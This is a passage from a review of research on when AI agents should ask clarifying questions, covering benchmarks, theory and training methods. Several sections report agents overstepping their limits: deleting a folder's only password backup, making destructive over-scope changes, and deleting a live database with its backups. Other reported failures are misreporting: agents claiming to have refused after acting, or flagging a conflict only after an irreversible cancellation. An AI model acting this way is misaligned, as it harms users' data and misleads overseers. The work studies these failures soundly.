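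The second experiment, with 120 people, varied how serious a mistake would be, which the first had held constant while varying the burden of the safe answer. People read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action. A wrong guess could mean opening the wrong cabinet or breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

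Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two possibilities instead of one, but a third made no further difference. When mistakes were more serious, ratings for asking rose by only about 4.5 points, and people rated acting directly as about 6.6 points less likely. Uncertainty had nearly the same effect on asking when mistakes were serious (21 points) as when they were minor (19), so this experiment gives little support to the idea that uncertainty matters more when mistakes are more serious.

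The responses were hypothetical, so nobody actually had to wait for an answer or replace a door. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model only to the first experiment because they saw no obvious common unit for wasted time and irreversible damage. The shredding example suggests that an exact conversion is often unnecessary if there is a safe default. Someone who can't tell which door to break down has a safe default only if they can leave the door alone.

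### Coding agents and warnings about consequences

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether software agents become more careful when a mistake would do more damage. They wrote 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. For each task, they varied how clearly the request stated what to do (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and whether it described a contained setting or one where mistakes would spread and be permanent (two levels). This gave 2,208 requests. The agents ran in isolated test environments with approval requests switched off.

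A program compared each environment before and after the run to detect two kinds of violation. In a wrong-target violation, the agent changed something other than the intended object. In an over-scope violation, the agent did something broader or more destructive than necessary, even if it had the right object. Across five combinations of agent program and language model, agents committed at least one violation in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs, and in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted.

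Warnings about consequences had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the request described a contained setting and in 64.0 percent when it described a shared or live one. The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and a run can include both kinds of violation.

| | Exact target named | Vaguest target | Contained setting | Shared or live setting |
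|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no violation | 67.9% | 8.6% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| Over scope | 31.4% | 87.0% | 54.9% | 54.3% |

The reasoning in the shredding example implies that an agent unsure of its target should become less willing to act as the possible damage grows, but the agents in this test mostly didn't. Only a quarter of the requests in the averages named the exact target, where acting could be right however serious the setting.

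Agents asked the user in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 asked most often, in 42.0 percent of runs in the contained setting and 47.1 percent in the shared or live one. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something specific to ask about, whereas a warning indicates danger without identifying a missing fact. An agent could still respond to a warning by asking for confirmation or taking a step it can undo.

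Telling an agent what it may touch seems more useful, although the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests that could lead them to do more than the user wanted. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted the backup.

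The researchers ran 76 such scenarios in Claude Code with and without a block of text headed "Scope of consent". The table shows how often the agent did something outside its authority.

| Language model | With the consent text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

These differences probably overstate the usual effect. In a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording, files and other details, being explicit about the limits reduced violations by only about 3 percentage points in the two models with reported results, which could easily be chance. Results on the smaller set also varied between runs. Without the consent text, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1 percent of scenarios in one run and 6.6 percent in another.

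The choice of agent program made a larger difference. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of the larger set, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for the three more permissive programs. OpenHands still completed about 75 percent of tasks, while the others completed 70 to 74 percent. The programs differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap. Real users may also approve requests too readily. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests, though many of those approvals may be justified.

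### Guarantees when mistakes are permanent

Learning systems usually improve by trial and error, which doesn't work if the first mistake is fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when an agent can avoid fatal mistakes by asking a mentor. In each round, the agent either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of its chances in each one, so even an agent that is 99.9 percent safe in every round has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

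They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor it asks never would. The proof divides possible situations into a growing number of types, where an answer about one type reveals nothing about the others. The agent never gets to ask about most types, so it has to guess, and the small risks add up.

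The positive result also assumes that the mentor's choices follow a rule from a family the agent knows in advance, and that this family is simple enough for the agent to learn the rule in ordinary conditions. Similar situations must also call for similar actions. If the owner said to shred last month's bank statement, shredding this month's should be almost as safe as doing what the owner would say if asked again. Formally, the extra risk from reusing an answer is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

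The agent mostly follows a standard learning method and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks when a situation is unfamiliar. For example, before shredding some papers, it finds the most similar papers that the mentor has told it to shred, and asks if even those are too different. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero, and so does its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

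The upper limit on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question can shrink extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it shrinks as *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. After a million rounds, the limit is 10 percent with one feature but still 72 percent with ten.

The method also limits how often the agent asks without weighing the value of an answer against how much the question bothers the mentor. It assumes that the mentor always answers and that the agent never mishears. Its guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be almost as careless. The method supports a general policy of asking about unfamiliar situations, but it can't determine whether a robot should interrupt someone's phone call to ask.

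*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also do useful work, in a world that is never reset and where its actions have lasting effects. In the paper's example, an agent without help must choose between two untried actions and can't tell which leads to high rewards forever and which to low rewards forever. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier result, an agent that can ask a mentor for help achieves an average reward per round that approaches the mentor's, while asking less often over time.

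Their agent must measure the similarity between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. A tax form that looks like junk mail is dangerous because the agent mistakes the situation for a familiar one and doesn't ask.

### Recognising an irreversible action

All of these methods are less useful if the agent doesn't realise that an action is permanent, but it doesn't need to be certain. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a folder has no backup. Wrongly deleting the folder would lose 600 minutes without a backup and 2 minutes with one. The expected loss from a wrong deletion is 0.05 × 600 + 0.95 × 2, or about 32 minutes, so the agent should treat the deletion as serious even though it is probably reversible. Checking for a backup would be better still, because it takes none of the user's time.

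It is harder to protect against an agent that is wrongly sure a backup exists. One response is to write down in advance what each action does, so that the agent doesn't have to judge for itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into classes and counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. *POLAR* (2026) uses written annotations to score each action. The score is highest if another action can exactly reverse the original, lower if another action can only make up for part of the loss, and zero if the original uses something up or has effects outside the system. As a comparison, *POLAR* also has a language model label each action "reversible" or "irreversible", but these labels can't express partial reversals, such as a refund that returns the money for a cancelled flight but not the seat.

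Written labels of which actions are reversible can be wrong too, because the same action may be reversible one day and permanent the next. *Revisable by Design* assumes the share of reversible actions in a task is known before the work starts. *POLAR* allows for actions that are reversible only under certain conditions, and checks whether those conditions hold at the time. This check matters for deletions, because a backup that existed last week may no longer exist.

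In the PocketOS incident of 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database together with backups stored on the same volume, so a label saying that the database could be restored from backup would have been wrong. Ji and colleagues report that the agent's task was meant for a test environment but that the instruction didn't enforce this limit. Their account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether the agent misread an unclear instruction or disregarded a clear one. A clarifying question could have helped if the instruction was unclear, but if the agent disregarded a clear one, the company would have needed a control that blocked the deletion whatever the agent believed.

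*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that agents acted more when they could undo the action. But it also found that when a request matched more than one record, one model often went ahead with an irreversible cancellation. In 63 percent of those runs, the model's final message mentioned the other match, too late for the user to do anything about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

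Whether an agent should ask before a permanent action also depends on what would be lost. Deleting the junk files in Qu and colleagues' folder was as permanent as deleting the password backup, so an agent that asked about every permanent deletion would have bothered the user about the junk too. To ask only about the backup, the agent had to read the file and recognise that no other copy existed.

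## How often, and when, current agents ask

How often an agent asks depends greatly on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, asked questions in 79 percent of runs in one test of office tasks but in 23 percent of runs in another test based on the same collection of tasks. The evidence in this section comes from simulated users, except for one experiment with 76 people and the usage records of a commercial coding agent.

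### Removing information from a complete task

Researchers usually take a task with complete instructions and remove some of the information. They run the agent on the complete version, on the incomplete version, and on the incomplete version with a simulated user who knows what is missing. The difference between the first two results shows how much the missing information matters, and the third shows how much of the lost performance the agent recovers by asking questions.

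Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete tasks from three existing collections: short tasks with online tools, office work in a simulated software company, and repairs to real programs. A language model divided each instruction into pieces and sorted them into four types. Goals describe what to produce, constraints set rules and thresholds, inputs identify the files or systems to use, and context supplies background, such as who "the team" is. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces from each instruction.

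To find out which gaps mattered, the researchers ran agents several times on each incomplete task. They called a gap critical if the agent always failed, divergent if it succeeded only sometimes, and harmless if it always succeeded. The final set has 121 critical, 94 divergent and 70 harmless gaps. These classes partly reflect the agents' abilities, since a better agent might find a missing file by itself. The researchers also discarded deletions that left a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear instruction, even if the original asked only for those aged 18 to 34.

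The next table shows the results for the short tool tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three tries.

| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
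| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Questions recovered between 43 and 67 percent of the loss. The first three models scored 100 percent on the complete tasks because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models had already solved at least once. The models would probably score lower if they repeated the complete tasks, so their true recovery may be somewhat better.

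Results differed more between models on the programming tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of runs and its success rate did not improve, but it had solved 79 percent of the tasks without asking. On the office tasks, asking raised each model's success rate by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

### Too many questions, too few, and misread answers

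On the short tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly two and a half times as many. Pu and colleagues compare models by their gain per question, which can favour an agent that rarely asks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on the office tasks, but it asked in only 18 percent of runs and gained 4.8 points, against 7.1 for Opus 4.5. Under the break-even rule, an agent should keep asking as long as the benefit of the next question exceeds the burden of asking it, even if its average gain per question falls.

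A language model also looked for mistakes in the runs where the agent had asked something. One run could contain several kinds of mistake.

| Model | Asked too much | Asked too little | Misread the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% | 8% |

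These figures understate how often agents ask too little, because they leave out runs in which the agent asked nothing. They may also overstate how often agents ask too much, because the simulated user answered only questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment. A real person might have had an opinion about other details too.

Whether agents notice missing information also seems to depend on how the instruction is worded. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail entirely sometimes made the gap easier to notice. People often give vague instructions, so tests that only delete details may overstate how well agents notice gaps in ordinary use.

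### Gaps that appear during the work

The test by Trinh and colleagues has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that appear as the agent works. For instance, a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit, and the agent has to search the database to find out that it doesn't contain one either. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could only read the task, and 61 percent when it could also explore the database.

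Each gap had one correct resolution that the agent couldn't look up or realistically guess. A language model played the user and gave the resolution only if the agent asked about that gap. In the next table, a task again counts as solved if one of three tries succeeded.

| Task and model | Solved with complete information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
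| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Programming, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

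The success rates are low partly because one unresolved gap was enough to fail the task. An agent that had a 61 percent chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, would find all four in only 14 percent of tries. The share of gaps found is therefore a better measure of how well agents notice missing information.

Some agents noticed a problem and still didn't ask. Trinh and colleagues found that in 45 percent of the cases where Opus 4.6 failed to do what the user wanted, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often proceeded on a false belief without showing any doubt.

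Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns of the table into one score, the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5 percent, because 8 percent of its questions are relevant. The score penalizes indiscriminate questioning, but it counts every gap equally and doesn't account for how much a question bothers the user, so it can't show whether a particular question was worth asking.

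### Noticing a gap but underestimating it

An agent can also stop asking too soon because it treats one answer as enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), using 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of the problems, they could calculate exactly how many missing facts the model needed.

In a version of one of their examples, the model is told that an animal can swim and must decide whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the model asks whether the animal has gills and the answer is yes, it is a shark. But if the animal is a turtle, the model also has to ask whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. A model that plans for only one question will often have to guess.

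The models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only slightly, because they still had trouble identifying which facts they needed. They could solve the logic problems when they had all the facts, so weak reasoning about the final answer doesn't explain the failures.

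A poor first question did little harm if the second was useful, because those models obtained enough information nearly as often as models that started with a useful question. Models also did better when they asked questions one at a time than when they asked the same number at once, since each answer could guide the next question. Most people in the earlier online study, however, preferred to receive a robot's questions together. An agent could compromise by grouping only the questions that don't depend on each other's answers.

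In most of these tests, a program answered every question instantly and correctly, and asking had no penalty. Saving someone's time therefore doesn't explain why the models stopped asking early. A penalty for asking would probably make them stop even sooner.

### How the value of an answer changes during a task

An agent may have to redo work if an answer arrives late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this effect on 84 of the incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues. They prevented the agent from asking and supplied the missing information themselves, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions that the same model usually took with complete instructions.

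They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent did more work that depended on the missing information. In their model, an answer is worth at most (1 − *C*) times its initial value, where *C* is the share of the work so far that depends on that information. *C* should rise quickly when the goal is missing, because the goal affects almost everything the agent does, whereas a missing file name affects only the steps that use the file. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo earlier work, so it is too low for a robot that can simply move the papers from the drawer to the shelf.

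The table shows the share of cases solved in at least one of three tries. A case is one task paired with one model, and the case counts are in brackets.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks: goal (18) | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool tasks: input (28) | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
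| Tool tasks: constraint (23) | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Tool tasks: context (5) | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Programming: goal (21) | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Programming: input (24) | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Programming: constraint (31) | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Programming: context (12) | 75% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% |

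Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of the task, while an answer about an input stays useful until about halfway. The result about goals comes from the short tool tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 percent point was the first or second action. The drop from 78 to 50 percent was a difference of five cases out of 18. In the programming tasks, learning the goal still helped 90 percent of the way through.

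In the paper's table, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all helped in the programming tasks, which contradicts its claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Late answers did the clearest harm in the tool tasks with a missing input, but the gap there, between 25 and 33 percent, is about two cases. The results for missing background are too erratic to interpret, since agents with complete instructions did worse on programming than agents that never got the background.

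Early answers usually seem better, particularly about the goal. Late answers also wasted more work. As the answer came later in the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that an agent with complete instructions wouldn't have taken rose from zero to 22 percent. An agent should therefore ask about an unclear goal before it starts, but it can often look for a missing file before asking, because it may find the file.

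### When agents ask unprompted

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask during 300 runs of the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its runs, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent of its runs, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. The models did ask late, but the evidence that late questions about goals lose their value comes mainly from the tool tasks. In the office tasks, supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point, and agents with complete instructions solved only 20 percent of them. The researchers also call GPT-5.2 an over-asker because it asked in 52 percent of runs, but they had removed something from every task, so that percentage alone doesn't show that any question was unnecessary.

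Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on tasks from the same office collection and found that they asked much more often: 87 percent of the time for GPT-5.2, 79 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 32 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The two tests used different selections of tasks and probably differed in other ways. The models ranked in the same order in both, so the tests are better evidence of which model asks more than of how often any model asks. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

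### Putting a price on questions

The simplest way to influence how often an agent asks is to tell it how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues tried this with Sonnet 4.5 on the short tool tasks. The score in the table is the average share of a task's requirements that the agent met.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score from questions |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
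| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The 124 questions to the very busy user raised the average score by about 0.13 points each. When the user was waiting, the agent asked 142 more questions, which added only about 0.06 points each. So when the agent asked less, it mostly dropped less valuable questions, as the break-even rule recommends. But the agent had no way to know from "very busy" whether a question would waste ten seconds or ten minutes.

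Developers can set an exact price through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward over many practice tasks. The reward can be the value of the finished task minus a fixed price for each question. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and a question really takes half a minute. Suppose also that the agent receives four kinds of instruction equally often, with a 1, 10, 30 or 50 percent chance of a wrong guess. If the agent learns perfectly, different prices have these effects:

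| Price per question in training | Asks when the chance of error is above | Kinds of instruction it asks about | Average time the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 minutes | 0.5% | 4 of 4 | 0.50 minutes |
| 0.5 minutes (correct) | 5% | 3 of 4 | 0.40 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 40% | 1 of 4 | 1.15 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 60% | None | 2.28 minutes |

In this example, the high penalties for asking waste more time than the low one, but the low one would waste more if most instructions were clear. If 97 percent of instructions had only a 1 percent chance of error and each of the other kinds made up 1 percent, the agent trained with a penalty of 0.05 minutes would still waste half a minute per instruction, while the agent trained with a penalty of 4 minutes would waste only about 0.14. The right penalty is the same in both cases, but the time wasted by setting it wrong depends on how often people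 give unclear instructions.

Trinh and colleagues penalized questions less directly when they trained a model with 32 billion parameters. The model earned 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Without the other rewards, asking would raise the expected score if the question had more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant. The model also earned a bonus at the end equal to the share of gaps it had found. With four gaps, this bonus lowers the threshold to about 15 percent, so the reward favors asking even when a question will probably be irrelevant.

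The training improved both the questions and the success rate on 30 new tasks in each field. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa. But the instructions for every practice task had several gaps, so a model trained this way might ask too much when the instructions are complete. The new tasks couldn't test for this because their instructions had gaps too.

To decide well when to ask, an agent needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, even if it correctly weighs the drawbacks of asking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave a language model puzzles in which one of three boxes held a prize. The model could choose a box immediately or check one first, which reduced the prize. It followed the best strategy in 94 percent of the puzzles when it knew the probability for each box, compared with 23 percent when it didn't. It could hardly have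 done well without the probabilities, so the result mainly shows that it could weigh them correctly when it had them. In a separate coding task, reinforcement learning alone didn't reliably teach the model to take such probabilities into account. The study tested decisions about when to run tests and searches rather than when to ask people questions, but the trade-off is similar.

The right penalty for asking also differs between users. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that pay to consult a stronger model. Its method keeps a table of how valuable it is to consult or stay silent in each situation, so developers can recalculate the agent's decisions for a new price without retraining its language model. An assistant for people could use a similar table to ask less when its user is in a meeting.

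### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

A reward based only on the finished task tells the agent little about which question helped. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead rewarded each question for making the user's true goal seem more probable. They trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of another agent, which handled requests to an online shop or an airline. The reward was

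log *P*(true goal, after the answer) − log *P*(true goal, before the question),

averaged over the pieces of text that describe the goal. Ignoring the averaging, an answer that raises the probability from 20 to 80 percent earns 1.39, and one that raises it from 90 to 95 percent earns only 0.05. An exchange that lowers the probability has a negative reward, and not asking earns zero. The model can therefore learn to stay silent without an explicit price, but its reward doesn't depend on how busy the user is or how much harm a mistake would do.

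The researchers trained the model with a simulated user who revealed information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. With a user who also answered vague questions, the model could have earned rewards for asking them. They trained it on shop requests and tested it alongside five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Who asked the questions | Average success | Questions per task |
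|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 |
| Larger untrained model | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Small trained model | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The trained model asked less than half as many questions as the larger one and was more useful. The gain was small in absolute terms, about 1.4 points on the shop tasks and 5.4 on the airline tasks. That is roughly two or three extra tasks in each set per agent. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, the one agent they tested had a lower average success rate than it did with no questions.

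Asking more questions didn't always help, even though there was no penalty for asking. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, one agent's success rate rose from about 15 to more than 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. In theory, without a penalty, an extra answer can't hurt an agent that uses it correctly, but these agents may have lost track of important details as the conversation grew longer.

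This type of reward has two practical weaknesses. First, the developers must know the user's true goal, which they do in a simulation but rarely in ordinary use. Second, Deng and colleagues calculated the probabilities with the model they were training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) warns that this can make the reward drift as the model changes, so the same question may earn a different reward later in training.

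*CLEAT* (2026) estimates the value of a question more directly, by comparing paired runs of a task. A separate controller learns to predict this value and has the agent ask only if the prediction is positive. The method updates its predictions throughout training, because an answer that helps a weak agent may be unnecessary once the agent improves.

### A trained questioner with real people

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions and tested it with real people. The assistant asks what a user wants in a picture, then writes a description for an image generator. To train it, they removed details from long picture descriptions and rewarded it for the share of those details it recovered.

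Limiting simulated users' patience discouraged over-asking without a penalty for each question. Some users stopped answering when their patience ran out, and the assistant couldn't predict when. An assistant that began with an unimportant question might never get to ask an important one. The assistant therefore learns to ask the most useful questions first, but limited patience gives it no reason to ask fewer questions of a user who is willing to keep answering.

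In a preregistered study, 76 people used the assistant in 456 sessions to try to reproduce a reference picture. The trained assistant helped people match the picture significantly better than the untrained version did, with significantly fewer questions and less total time. This is good evidence that skills learned from simulated users can help real people. However, the participants had the desired picture in front of them, so they could answer most questions easily. Someone with only a rough idea of a picture may have no answer to a question about the colour of the curtains.

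### Questions in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records of ordinary work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, including about 500,000 interactive sessions. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent.

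Many of the agent's stops had nothing to do with an unclear instruction. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
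| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 percent of the stops were clearly to clarify a vague request, though some stops to offer a choice between approaches may also have been clarifying questions. Another 11 percent were to ask for confirmation. Claude sorted the reasons, and Anthropic couldn't check them against the conversations because of its privacy rules. The records also cover only one company's product over a few months, and features such as a planning mode may have affected how often Claude asked.

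The higher rate on complex tasks is consistent with an agent that asks when it is unsure, but it doesn't show that the questions were worthwhile. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also offer more opportunities to ask, so even an agent that asked at random would probably ask more questions.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of wrong guesses. Experienced users interrupted more often, but they also let the agent work without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users. They may have been correcting mistakes that newer users prevented by refusing approval. Users also can't interrupt to correct mistakes they haven't noticed, so the records may not show the most harmful guesses.

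Developers could learn more by having the agent privately record its best guess before each question. If the answers matched its guesses 98 percent of the time, most of the questions were probably unnecessary, unless mistakes would have been severe. To learn about the questions it didn't ask, developers would have to make the agent ask in a few randomly chosen cases where it would normally guess, then count how often the answer changed what it did.
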